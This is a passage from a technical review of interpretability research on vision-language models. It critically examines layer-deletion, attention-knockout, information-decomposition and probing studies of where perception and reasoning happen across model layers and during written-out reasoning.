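In the 2B model, deleting layers according to the mathematical ranking preserved mathematics best, and using the other ranking preserved perception best. In the 4B model, random deletion preserved mathematics better than either ranking did. Deleting mostly early layers hurt both abilities in the 2B model but hardly affected the mathematics and perception scores in the 4B model. Neither result fits a division in which early layers handle perception and the other layers handle reasoning, although fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage.

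At this budget, the layers deleted based on the mathematical ranking were mainly late ones, because those changed mathematical inputs least. Khaki and colleagues therefore suggest that the middle layers are critical for reasoning and that some late layers are redundant. However, they measure losses against the model before fine-tuning, so those losses include the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning alone cut the 2B model's score on ChartQA from 79.7 to 32.6, and the best version with 10% of its layers deleted scored 32.7, so almost none of the apparent loss on charts came from deleting layers.

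### Attention and the right part of the image

Removing a layer can show that a model needs it, but not whether the layer attends to the relevant part of an image. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the second question, with 1,000 images and 31,433 masks. Each mask marks the pixels that support a concept such as "mirror", "red" or "sitting". The researchers give a model an image and a fixed caption, then measure how well the attention from each concept's word to the image matches that concept's mask. Their score, average precision, is high when the areas that receive the most attention lie inside the mask.

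On average across 26 models, the match was poor in early layers, best at middle-to-late relative depth, and fell sharply near the end. The best model scored 31.2 overall, compared with 5.8 for random maps, so even good matches were far from exact.

The clearest localisation is for a perceptual task and appears well into the stack, although earlier layers may have refined the image tokens first, as with the object names that Kim and colleagues studied. The average curve is consistent with either a broad band in every model or narrow peaks at different depths in different models. In their swap experiments, Shi and colleagues reported blocks of two or three layers for individual functions, and averaging many such blocks could produce VIGOR's smooth rise.

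Chen, Li and Peng acknowledge that a model may not use what it attends to, and they tested only captions. A model comparing two objects might attend to them in different layers than a model given a caption that already names both.

### Compensation and disturbance after removal

Damaging one part of a model can change where processing happens in another part. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) blocked attention in the last 6, 12, 18 or all 24 layers of a vision encoder. In LLaVA-13B, the language model still recovered which part of an object each region showed, but the sharp rises in this information moved to later layers as the damage increased. A removal experiment could therefore place perception later than it occurs in the intact model.

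Removing several layers together does not solve the problem, because the effects of removing each layer don't add up. When Liu and colleagues disabled layers 6 and 13 of LLaVA together, the mathematics score fell by 3.8 points, although disabling one layer had raised it. In text-only models, *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) found that the joint effect on the output scores differed from the sum of the separate effects by 50% to 70%. The interactions were strongest between nearby layers. The amount of a missing update that later layers restored explained little of the pattern, so compensation is not the only reason the effects don't add up.

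Removing a layer may also do harm simply because it is a large disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes a control for this in an image-only model. It compares deleting a block with a disturbance of the same size and position that is unrelated to what the block computed. If both do equal harm, the harm from deletion is little evidence of the block's function. Liu and colleagues tried random weights, which made LLaVA produce gibberish, but they did not match the size of the disturbance to that of the removed contribution.

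Zero is not a neutral value, either. Suppose a component outputs 3 when the answer is yes and 1 when it is no. The neutral value is 2, so setting the output to zero pushes the model towards no more strongly than an ordinary no would. On the scale Ahmad and colleagues use, where +1 is the normal signal and −1 the opposite one, zeroing a yes in this example gives −2. The same deletion can therefore remove part of a signal on one question and reverse it on another.

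### Higher scores without a better ability

Pushing a model towards one answer can raise its test score. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B chose option A nearly three times as often as it should have on hard questions about similar-looking species, whether A came first or last. They estimated each model's preferences from prompts without meaningful content and from a sample of real questions, then subtracted a correction from the option scores. This raised accuracy on difficult questions without changing the model's layers.

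Disabling a layer could have the same effect. If a model can solve three of 20 test questions and answers A to the other 17, it scores 25% when A is right for two of those 17. If C is right for six of them, a removal that changes the model's default from A to C raises the score to 45%. That 20-point gain equals the largest that Liu and colleagues report, yet the model's perception and reasoning have not changed. LLaVA's normal score on that task was 10%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing if the questions have four options, so even making its answers more random would tend to raise the score. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would help to distinguish a change of preference from a real improvement.

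Written explanations can also show that a model reached a correct answer by luck. Liu and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA solves a geometry problem with one layer's attention disabled. The problem gives lengths of 8, 4 and 6 and asks for a fourth, which is 6 × 12 ÷ 8 = 9 by similar triangles. LLaVA chose 9, but it did so by applying Pythagoras's theorem to 8 and 4 and rounding 8.944 up. An accuracy score counts that answer as a success for mathematical reasoning.

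## Measuring how image information passes into text

Attention knockout blocks only selected exchanges between tokens, whereas disabling a layer's attention, as Liu and colleagues did, stops all of them in that layer. Two studies from late 2024 used knockout to find the layers where image information moves into the question tokens and from there into the answer. A 2026 study tried to measure, at every layer, how much information about the answer the image tokens and the question tokens each provide.

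### Two knockout studies from 2024

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They took six kinds of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, and kept only questions the model usually answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked attention in the nine layers centred on it and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

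When the researchers stopped the question tokens from attending to the image, the probability fell by about 60% on average with windows centred on layers 0 to 4, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six kinds of question. They then separated the patches showing the objects in the question from the rest of the image, and found that the early drop came mostly from the rest of the image and the later one mostly from the objects. They conclude that the question tokens first receive a general impression of the picture and then details of the relevant objects.

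In the middle layers, the result passes from the question tokens to the last token. The correct answer could be read from the last token about halfway through the model's layers, though in lower case. In later layers, the capitalised form replaced it.

These depths are approximate because a window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8. With wider windows, the two drops merged into one.

Kaduri and colleagues found that early transfers mattered much less in InternVL2-76B. When they let the other tokens attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the model, the descriptions still scored 0.75 to 0.81 for agreement with the originals. The automatic judge gave about 0.8 when a knockout had almost no effect. Yet the generated words attended to the image most in the first few layers, which is another case where attention is a poor guide to how much the model uses the information.

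A knockout can also change the route it is meant to reveal. When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct path from the image to the last token, the models could switch to the path through the question tokens and still perform well. Without any disruption, Qwen3-VL-4B read the image tokens directly to locate a single object in pictures of simple coloured shapes, but relied mostly on the question tokens to do so in photographs.

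Three of the six kinds of question that Zhang and colleagues used include two possible answers, such as wood or metal. This wording may have favoured the path through the question tokens, as it did for object identity in Salazar and colleagues' tests.

### Four parts of the information about an answer

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, applied a method called partial information decomposition to the same six kinds of question in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. It starts from mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit settles a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If V stands for the hidden states of the image tokens, L for those of the question tokens and Y for the answer, then:

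I(V, L; Y) = R + U(V) + U(L) + S

R is redundant information, which the image tokens and the question tokens each provide on their own. U(V) is vision-unique information, available only from the image tokens, and U(L) is language-unique information, available only from the question tokens. S is synergy, the information available only from both sets together.

Suppose a picture shows either a cat or a dog, and the question is either "Is this a cat?" or "Is this a dog?", with all four combinations equally likely. Given only the picture or only the question, yes and no are equally likely. The two together determine the answer, so the full bit of information about it is synergy. Now suppose the question tokens attend to the image and add the animal's identity to their own hidden states.

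| | Image tokens hold | Question tokens hold | R | U(V) | U(L) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | Animal shown | Animal named | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the transfer | Animal shown | Animal named and animal shown | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The question tokens alone now determine the answer. Synergy has fallen to zero and the full bit of information counts as language-unique, even though the model has combined the image with the question.

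Wu and colleagues found little synergy, and their main conclusion, inferred from this, is that LLaVA translates visual evidence into language rather than fusing the two. But LLaVA's image tokens cannot attend to the question, so any fusion has to happen in the text tokens, where this measure will tend to count it as language-unique. Synergy should therefore be low whether LLaVA translates the visual evidence or fuses it with language.

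### From hidden states to bits

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, too many for a direct estimate from about 900 questions per task. Wu and colleagues therefore simplify them, separately for each layer:

1. They average the hidden states of all image tokens into one vector, and those of all question tokens into another.
2. Principal component analysis reduces each vector to the few dozen directions that hold 95% of the variation.
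3. A normalising flow, which is a reversible neural network, reshapes the values towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Reshaping each variable separately in this way leaves the mutual information unchanged.
4. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the information follows from a formula:

I(A; B) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.9, for example, gives 1.2 bits. The last step divides the total. Redundancy is the smaller of the two separate amounts, and subtraction gives the unique parts:

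R = min[I(V; Y), I(L; Y)]

U(V) = I(V; Y) − R

U(L) = I(L; Y) − R

Synergy is whatever remains of the total.

Averaging can hide details that a question depends on. An object that covers six of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches contributes about 1% of the average, and the second step may discard it. The average also ignores the order of the patches, so it preserves an object's position only as far as the individual tokens encode it. Wu and colleagues obtained similar curves when they took the maximum instead of the average, but the maximum ignores order too.

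### Results for six kinds of question

The table gives the decomposition at the final layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, in bits. The last two columns show the language-unique and synergistic parts as percentages of the total.

| Kind of question | R | U(V) | U(L) | S | U(L), % | S, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute (wood or metal?) | 1.13 | 2.01 | 14.18 | 1.71 | 74.5 | 9.0 |
| Choose a category (bed or door?) | 7.74 | 5.31 | 15.40 | 3.54 | 48.1 | 11.1 |
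| Choose a relation (left or right?) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 18.83 | 0.65 | 93.6 | 3.2 |
| Compare two objects | 0.22 | 0.01 | 24.54 | 0.83 | 95.9 | 3.2 |
| Logic (any women or men running?) | 0.07 | 0.58 | 12.62 | 0.35 | 92.7 | 2.6 |
| Position (where is the dog?) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 22.70 | 0.59 | 97.3 | 2.5 |

Wu and colleagues report an average language-unique share of about 82% and an average vision-unique share of about 6%. They report synergy below 2%, but it ranges from 2.5% to 11.1% in their own figures. Average synergy was 1.28 bits, so they may have confused bits with percentages.

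The curves have much the same shape for all six kinds of question. The vision-unique part is usually highest at layer 0 or 1 and declines from there. The language-unique part rises a little, usually dips near layer 13, and then grows quickly from about layers 17 to 20. The mixture varies most, with redundancy making up 24% of the total for category questions but less than 6% for every other kind.

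LLaVA-1.6 gave similar results. Its language-unique share averaged 80.7%, and the late rise started about one layer earlier. The two models' curves for each of the four parts had an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.98. However, the models share a vision encoder and have closely related language models, so their agreement is weak evidence about other model families.

The numbers are hard to interpret. The logic questions have yes/no answers, which carry at most one bit, but the parts in the table add up to 13.6 bits. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues define Y differently, as the score the model gives the correct answer. A continuous score can carry more than one bit, but the decomposition would then describe the model's confidence rather than its choice. Even then, 12.62 bits would require ρ² to be within 3 parts in 100 million of 1. The researchers advise caution about the absolute values.

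The percentages are uncertain too. Under the formulas above, at least one unique part must be zero, because R equals the smaller of the two amounts. Yet both parts are positive for five of the six kinds of question. Wu and colleagues must have either used a different rule from the one they describe or processed the results further without saying so.

### Cutting the question off from the image

To test their account, Wu and colleagues stopped the question tokens of LLaVA-1.6 from attending to the image in all 32 layers. They reasoned that if visual information normally moves into the question tokens, the block should keep it in the image tokens and raise the vision-unique part. They also predicted more synergy and a larger total, because the model would have to compensate in a less efficient way. The table shows values in bits before and after the block.

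| Kind of question | U(V) | S | Total | U(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 1.07 | 23.20 → 25.20 | 21.48 → 23.14 |
| Logic | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 15.45 → 16.09 | 14.09 → 14.63 |
| Position | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.25 | 29.02 → 31.93 | 27.98 → 30.63 |
| Comparison | 0.08 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 24.40 → 24.24 | 23.23 → 23.14 |
| Attribute | 2.33 → 2.47 | 1.85 → 1.76 | 19.18 → 18.77 | 13.73 → 13.27 |
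| Category | 5.20 → 5.43 | 3.50 → 3.37 | 30.56 → 30.29 | 14.17 → 13.79 |

Only relation and logic questions fit all three predictions. Wu and colleagues say attribute and category questions responded weakly because of redundancy, which would give the model other ways to reach the answer. That explanation is plausible for category questions, but less so for attribute questions, where redundancy was only 1.27 bits.

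The last column is a more serious problem for their account. When every layer is blocked, the question tokens receive nothing from the image, so their hidden states depend on the text alone. If the language-unique part consisted largely of visual information that had moved into the text, it should have collapsed, but it fell by at most 3% and rose by up to 9.5%. When Zhang and colleagues blocked only nine layers at a time in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 60%. Wu and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy after their knockout, which would help show whether the block worked.

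If it had, most of the language-unique part must come from the question's wording or from errors in the estimate. Wording can reveal a good deal, since a question that offers "wood or metal" rules out almost every other word. In that case, the large share of language-unique information is not evidence that visual information has been converted into language.

Growth in the language-unique part is not evidence of reasoning. Question tokens can help predict an answer because they contain a hint in the wording, a visual fact copied from the image, or a result the model has worked out, and only the last of these would involve reasoning. The timing also fits poorly with reasoning, since Zhang and colleagues could read the answer from the last token about halfway through the stack, whereas the language-unique part starts growing rapidly at about layer 19 of 32, or 59% of the way. At the final layer,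 only the last token still affects the next word.

### Three stages or a gradual change

Wu and colleagues divide their curves into visual injection (layers 0 to 10), consolidation (10 to 20) and language-dominant decision formation (20 to 32). The boundary at layer 20 is close to where the late rise starts. The boundary at layer 10 does not match any of the turning points they report, and the vision-unique part declines both before and after it, though more slowly after.

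The turning points also vary. In LLaVA-1.5, the late rise starts between layers 17 and 20, depending on the kind of question. For relation questions, the dip is at layer 11 in one of the paper's tables and at layer 8 in another, although both describe the same model. For comparison questions, there is no dip.

A gradual process can look on a graph as if it started suddenly. In a 32-layer model, a quantity that grows by 15% at every layer reaches only 11% of its final value by layer 16 and 33% by layer 24, so most of its growth comes in the last eight layers. To support separate stages, Wu and colleagues could have fitted one curve with breaks and one without to part of the data and compared how well each predicted the rest. Without such a test, their curves are better evidence for a gradual change that speeds up in later layers than for three separate stages.

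### A second decomposition with more synergy

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, divided information into the same four parts but found a much larger role for synergy. They tested 26 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On two of the sets, MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.75) and also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image.

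The researchers analyzed six smaller models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer by layer. They converted each layer's hidden state into scores for the possible answers, as if it were the last layer. Synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often weakened, and then rose sharply at the final layer. The language-unique part grew until the second-to-last layer and then usually fell. Wu and colleagues found it dominant at the very end.

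The difference probably comes from what each study counts as language. Xiu and colleagues used the image and text embeddings as their two sources and measured how these jointly predicted a layer's output. In the cat and dog example, the named animal and the pictured animal would stay in separate sources, so the bit would still count as synergy after the transfer. Wu and colleagues used the question tokens' current hidden states, which may already contain information from the image. Both curves could then describe the same transfer, and the measured synergy would depend on the choice of sources as well as on the model.

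The final spike that Xiu and colleagues report is also hard to interpret, because a hidden state may contain the answer well before it yields sensible scores when treated as the last layer's. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, the intermediate scores were so uninformative that the researchers left both models out of the layer curves. The InternVL and Qwen models showed more synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian showed more language-unique information, which is another reason not to generalise from two LLaVA models.

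### Image tokens that bypass the early layers

Visual instruction tuning is the training stage in which a language model learns to answer questions about images. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, examined its effects in seven models and concluded that it connects images to the intermediate layers, where the language model already represents meaning. In their account, images largely bypass the earliest layers, which turn word fragments into words and phrases.

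One test skipped chosen layers for the image tokens only and stopped text tokens from attending to image tokens in those layers. When image tokens skipped the first six layers, the models kept more than 90% of their performance on six benchmarks, on a scale where zero is the score without an image. But on text-only tasks, losing a few early layers reduced performance almost to the level of guessing.

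Skipping five layers at a time showed in which layers image processing mattered most. Separately, Palacios and colleagues measured in which layers the last token's hidden states were most similar for pictures of the same category, such as a kind of food or flower.

| Model | Layers | Largest loss from skipping | Categories clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Around layer 8 (25%) | Layer 12 (38%) |
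| InternVL2-8B | 32 | Around layer 12 (38%) | Layer 16 (50%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 36 | Around layer 16 (44%) | Layer 20 (56%) |

After the layers in the last column, the hidden states regrouped by the letter of the correct option. This agrees with Yu and Lee's evidence that late layers prepare the wording of the answer. Palacios and colleagues place a "semantic core" in the intermediate layers, but it is not a reasoning region, because grouping pictures of the same flower is perception.

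Palacios and colleagues' finding that the first six layers are unimportant seems to conflict with the large early drop that Zhang and colleagues found. Part of the explanation may be that Zhang and colleagues measured probability, while Palacios and colleagues measured performance. An answer whose probability falls by 60%, from 90% to 36%, may still be the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues also found a smaller early drop in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 than in the larger version. In addition, a nine-layer window centred on layer 4 reaches layer 8, where Palacios and colleagues found the greatest loss.

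In layers 6 to 12 of LLaVA-OneVision, stopping the text from attending to the image was harmless, but also removing the processing of the image tokens was not. The model evidently refines the image in those layers before it passes the results to the text. In LLaVA-1.5, processing and transfer took place in the same layers. Models with similar intermediate bands can therefore still differ in whether perception has its own layers.

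Palacios and colleagues also repeated the instruction tuning while updating only some of the layers. Scores are percentages of full tuning's performance on 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Intermediate layers only | All other layers only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (layers 6–16) | 98.9 | 93.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (layers 8–25) | 100.4 | 98.0 |

In LLaVA, training 11 intermediate layers helped more than training the other 21. The advantage was usually larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image. But as with Shi and colleagues' counting layers, this does not show where the model uses the ability. The gap was also small in OneVision, and training the outer layers recovered most of the performance in both models.

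Palacios and colleagues state that they chose generous ranges rather than looking for precise boundaries, and that they expected small shifts to make little difference. In all the models, image tokens could also skip the last layers without harming performance. However, the six benchmarks behind that result mostly require only a letter, a word or a short phrase as an answer, so they do not show whether a model needs the image for longer when it writes out its reasoning.

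## Written-out reasoning and continued use of the image

Most of the experiments so far measured the single pass through the layers that produces a short answer. With chain of thought, a model may make hundreds of passes, one for each token it writes. At each layer of every pass, it can attend to the stored keys and values of the image tokens as well as to the text already written.

When a model writes out its reasoning, later steps need not happen in later layers. In a single pass, only the layers after layer 45 can use a fact that emerges there. Once the model has written the fact down, even the first layer can use it for the next token. Suppose a model is counting the green objects in a picture and writes "a green star, a red circle, a green square, so two". It might recognise the star in its late layers while writing the first few words, then count the green objects in its early layers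 a dozen tokens later. Perception and reasoning could then happen at different times even if they used the same layers.

### Blocking the image during an answer

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues measured both dimensions, depth and time, in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (July 2026, later heavily revised). The revision mainly tests Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. In one task, the model sees six or seven coloured shapes and chooses from five options how many have a certain colour. In another, it answers counting questions about photographs from the TallyQA dataset.

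The method is attention knockout, as in the 2024 studies, but with two cutoffs. A token that the model writes cannot attend to the image if

layer ≥ ℓ or tokens already written ≥ τ

With τ = 32 and no layer cutoff, for example, the model can use the image for its first 32 tokens and not at all afterwards. The question's hidden states are unchanged and keep any information they already contain from the image. The knockout loss is accuracy without the block minus accuracy with it.

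When the model answered directly, blocking the answer-producing tokens' access to the image had no measurable effect at any depth. Blocking the question tokens' access reduced accuracy if the block began below about layer 44 in the synthetic task (a relative depth of 69%) or below about layer 24 in TallyQA (38%). Both tasks require counting and the model is the same, but a boundary estimated from one task would be off by about twenty layers for the other.

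The route also differs from the one Che and colleagues found in the 7-billion-parameter version, where the count moved directly from the image tokens to the last prompt token. The listed answer options may have favoured the route through the question, as they did for object identity in Salazar and colleagues' experiments. When the question tokens had no access to the image, the direct route could not make up for the loss.

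With chain of thought, limited here to 120 words, blocking only the answer tokens did lower accuracy. In the synthetic task, starting the block after 32 tokens caused about two-thirds as much accuracy loss as starting it after one token, and starting it after 64 tokens caused only a small loss. In TallyQA, the loss had faded by 32 tokens.

More surprisingly, blocking the written tokens' access to the image only in layers 40 to 63 did about as much harm as blocking it in all the layers, so access in the first 40 layers was of little use without access in the last 24. The late layers were evidently still taking in visual information, which fits Li, Li and Zhou's finding that these layers attend more to the image after reinforcement learning.

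The model's dependence on the image comes with the written-out text, not with the instruction to think step by step. When the researchers kept the instruction but made the model start its answer immediately, blocking the image during the answer again had no effect. The written-out text does not necessarily contain useful reasoning. On TallyQA, chain of thought was no more accurate than answering directly, and it was less accurate with the image blocked.

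### What the model has already written

A model might stop needing the image after a certain number of tokens, or once the text contains the facts needed to answer the question. Osaka and colleagues added text to the prompt to distinguish these possibilities. In some tests, the model had already said which quarter of the picture contained the only yellow star, and then had to count the green objects in that quarter. A correct first reply, such as "lower left", doesn't include the objects' colours, which the model needs for the count.

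| Text available before the answer | Gives the colours? | Does blocking the image lower accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| List of all objects with their attributes | Yes | No |
| The same list without colours | No | Yes |
| Unrelated text of the same length | No | Yes |
| Earlier reply that names only the quarter | No | Yes |
| Earlier reply that lists the quarter's objects by colour and shape | Yes | Hardly |
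| Earlier reply of the same length that lists only shapes | No | Yes |

None of these texts gives the count, so the model still had to count the objects. It could do so without the image if the text included the colours.

The same change occurred when the model wrote the colours itself. In the follow-up task, blocking the image before the model had written the colours lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, while blocking it afterwards did not change accuracy (0.0 points). Swapping the image's stored keys and values for those of another picture before the colours were in the text moved answers towards that picture's count, whereas disturbance alone would not favour one particular wrong count. The same swap had much less effect once the colours were written.

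In another test, the researchers gave the model identical opening text but varied whether the question tokens had been able to attend to the image. Blocking the image afterward had different effects in the two conditions, so the hidden states of text tokens can evidently carry visual information that the words don't express.

Colour counting suits this kind of explanation because a colour fits into one word and counting needs little other information. Models also don't always need to keep using the image. For questions about the colours of objects in photographs, blocking the image during the written reasoning did little harm as long as the question tokens had been able to use it. InternVL3-14B showed the same patterns in simple counting and with the earlier replies, but its results in the follow-up task differed less clearly between types of description.

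### From a visual access boundary to the information still needed

The first version of the study explained its results differently. It defined a Visual Access Boundary, the earliest layer from which the researchers could block the image while keeping accuracy within 5 points of a target. The table shows this layer for colour counting, with the relative depth in brackets. The target is the model's normal accuracy with the same kind of answer.

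| Model | Layers | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 25 (69%) | 34 (94%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 (71%) | 21 (75%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 43 (67%) | 52 (81%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 20 (71%) | 26 (93%) |
| InternVL3-14B | 48 | 36 (75%) | 36 (75%) |
| InternVL3-38B | 64 | 45 (70%) | 44 (69%) |

For direct answers, the boundary falls between 67% and 75% of the depth in all six models, which is unusually consistent for this field. This consistency may be specific to the task, since the revision found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B needed the image only up to about layer 24 for direct answers in TallyQA. With chain of thought, the boundary moved later in some models and did not move in others. The first version concluded that longer answers do not require image access in proportionally more layers.

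The boundary is sharper in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, changing the tolerance from 3 to 10 points moved it by at most two layers. In the 7B model, chain of thought reached 85% accuracy at counting shapes, compared with 77% for direct answers. The boundary was at layer 19 when accuracy had to stay close to 85%, but half the model earlier, at layer 5, when accuracy only had to come close to 77%. If the image had become unnecessary at a single layer, both targets would have given the same boundary.

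The revision also changes the interpretation of the layer limit for direct answers. The first version described it as a limit on the generated tokens' access to the image. When the revised experiments blocked different groups of tokens separately, only the question tokens needed the image, up to about the same depth. Layer 43 is therefore probably where the question tokens finish collecting the count from the image.

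The revision relates dependence on the image to the information that the current question still requires. This can explain why a sentence that lists colours makes the image dispensable while an equally long sentence that lists shapes does not, and why a second question about the same picture can make the image necessary again. A fixed boundary can explain neither result. However, neither version included tasks designed to require repeated inspection, such as tracing a path through a maze, where it would be hard to put everything needed into a short text.

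### Single judgements and their combination

Writing out its reasoning can also help a model combine facts that it recognises one at a time. Xu and colleagues tested this with their Composite question, which the models had answered far less reliably than questions about single facts. Each side of a Composite picture shows 8 to 12 partly hidden red or blue shapes, and the model has to say which side has more red circles. Each picture has a partner with the same shapes in the same positions, but with the colours reassigned so that the other side has more red circles.

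The researchers counted how many pictures each model got right and for how many of the 100 pairs it got both pictures right. They call the second measure pair-consistent accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Pictures, direct | Pictures, with reasoning | Pairs, direct | Pairs, with reasoning | Reasoning cut off by the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.5 | 80.0 | 26 | 67 | 19.0 |
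| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 94.0 | 36 | 89 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 52.0 | 73.5 | 7 | 57 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 57.5 | 54.5 | 15 | 34 | 42.0 |
| Average | 58.6 | 75.5 | 21.0 | 61.8 | 16.6 |

Reasoning raised pair-consistent accuracy by 40.8 points on average. Without it, the models got both pictures right in only 21% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from independent guesses. Gemma-4-12B got 115 of 200 pictures right when it answered directly, but both pictures in only 15 pairs. It must therefore have got exactly one picture right in each of the other 85 pairs, by giving both pictures the same answer. Some of the improvement from reasoning therefore comes from models starting to respond to the difference between the two pictures.

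Reasoning may have improved the models' perception as well as their ability to combine facts. The models recognised a single partly hidden shape about 78% of the time, and a Composite picture contains 16 to 24 of them. While writing, a model can examine the shapes one after another, which may help it both recognise and count them. Blocking the image partway through these answers, as Osaka and colleagues did in their own study, would help to separate the two effects.

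Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, tested more directly whether missing facts explain such failures. They showed models a grid of cards, each with a cost, a weight and other attributes, and asked for a set that met several conditions. With eight cards, the model had to choose three, so there were 56 possible sets. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but chose a valid set in only 19.75% of cases. With the whole grid in view, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about single cards correctly for 362 of its 400 eight-card grids, but chose a valid set for only 5.8% of those 362.

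Replacing the picture with text raised Gemma-3-27B's score to 33.5%, so seeing the cards is only part of the difficulty. Dai and colleagues also trained probes on the last prompt token and could decode information about which cards belonged to the valid set. Replacing hidden states with those from a clean run corrected some failed decisions, and the range of layers where this worked varied between models. They caution that the error may not have arisen in those layers.

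### A boundary measured in one pass

To follow how an answer develops, Xu and colleagues trained probes at five points, from just before the written reasoning began to just before the final choice. For each model, they used the same layer at all five points: layer 17 in Qwen3.5-4B, 16 in Qwen3.5-9B, 20 in Gemma-4-12B and 1 in Gemma-4-E4B. The probes were not consistently accurate before the reasoning, but by the last reasoning token they predicted the correct side with high accuracy in all four models.

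The choice of layers is not very informative, because Xu and colleagues chose them by how well they represented the answer before the reasoning, when there was little to represent, so chance may have played a large part. But in Gemma-4-E4B, layer 1, one of the model's first, held the outcome of a comparison after the reasoning that the model could barely make when it answered directly. The model had probably written the answer, or the counts behind it, a few tokens earlier, so layer 1 only had to retrieve that information from the text.

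A boundary measured in one pass therefore describes how the layers process one token in one context. That is most of the computation for a direct answer but only a small part of it for a long one, and the layers' roles may be different at the next token. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, late layers helped read the image while the model was writing down colours, but were hardly needed to read it once the colours were in the text. Editing those layers to change how the model reasons could also change which facts it writes down, and an error in those facts would carry over into every later step.

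Xu and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at different points and asked for the answer immediately. The answer was often correct well before the model would have stopped. They then trained a detector to end the reasoning at such a point, which shortened it by 79.1% on MMStar and raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. But much of the gain came from cases in which the model would otherwise have run out of space. Qwen3.5-4B gained 96 correct answers in those cases and lost 95 in cases where it would have finished normally, so some of the later steps were needed.

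### Facts that a probe can read but the answer does not reflect

A model may have to write a fact down before it can reason with it, even when a probe can read that fact from its hidden state. The first version of Osaka and colleagues' study compared what a probe could read about a single object with what Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered when asked. The last column shows a different task, in which the model filled in the missing attribute for every object in a crowded picture. Each attribute has four possible values, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

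| Attribute | Probe, one object | Model's answer, one object | Model's answers, several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Shape | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.5 |
| Location | 97.1 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| Size | 89.2 | 28.3 | 47.9 |
| Angle | 95.4 | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The gap for location is about 66 points, but it can't all be due to information the model is unable to use, because the model correctly located 77.1% of objects in crowded pictures, which should be harder. The way the question was asked, or the format of the answer, probably lowered the single-object score. The probe also read the last image token after the final layer, where its hidden state can no longer influence the answer. Location information presumably existed in earlier layers too, but the comparison does not show whether later layers could use it.

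The study's other evidence that naming a fact matters is more convincing. Chain of thought tended to improve counting most for attributes that the model could name reliably. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B the relevant attribute of each object as text instead of a picture, reasoning helped with all five attributes. These included size and angle, for which it had helped little with pictures. This suggests that the difficulty was in turning the image into words rather than in counting.

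*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar gap for yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. When a model answered wrongly, Zhang decoded the hidden states of its middle layers as if they came from the last layer. At least one of those layers favoured the correct answer in 74.5% of errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% in InternVL3-8B. The signal was strongest at about one third of the depth in LLaVA, one half in Qwen and two thirds in InternVL3. Yet replacing hidden states at these layers corrected none of 50 answers in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 at any single position in InternVL3.

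Neither result establishes that the models contained the correct answer and failed to use it. When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers had favoured "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases, but when it wrongly answered "yes", they had favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. In these errors, the middle layers favoured "yes" almost regardless of what the photograph showed, and a constant "yes" will often be right by chance.

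The replacement test has a different problem. The new hidden states came from other questions, which the model had answered correctly and whose correct answer was the opposite of the original question's. If the model had wrongly answered "no" to the original question, its answer to the other question was also "no", and the hidden state from that question should have pushed it towards "no" again. One would therefore expect the replacement not to produce "yes", even if the model relied heavily on that layer.

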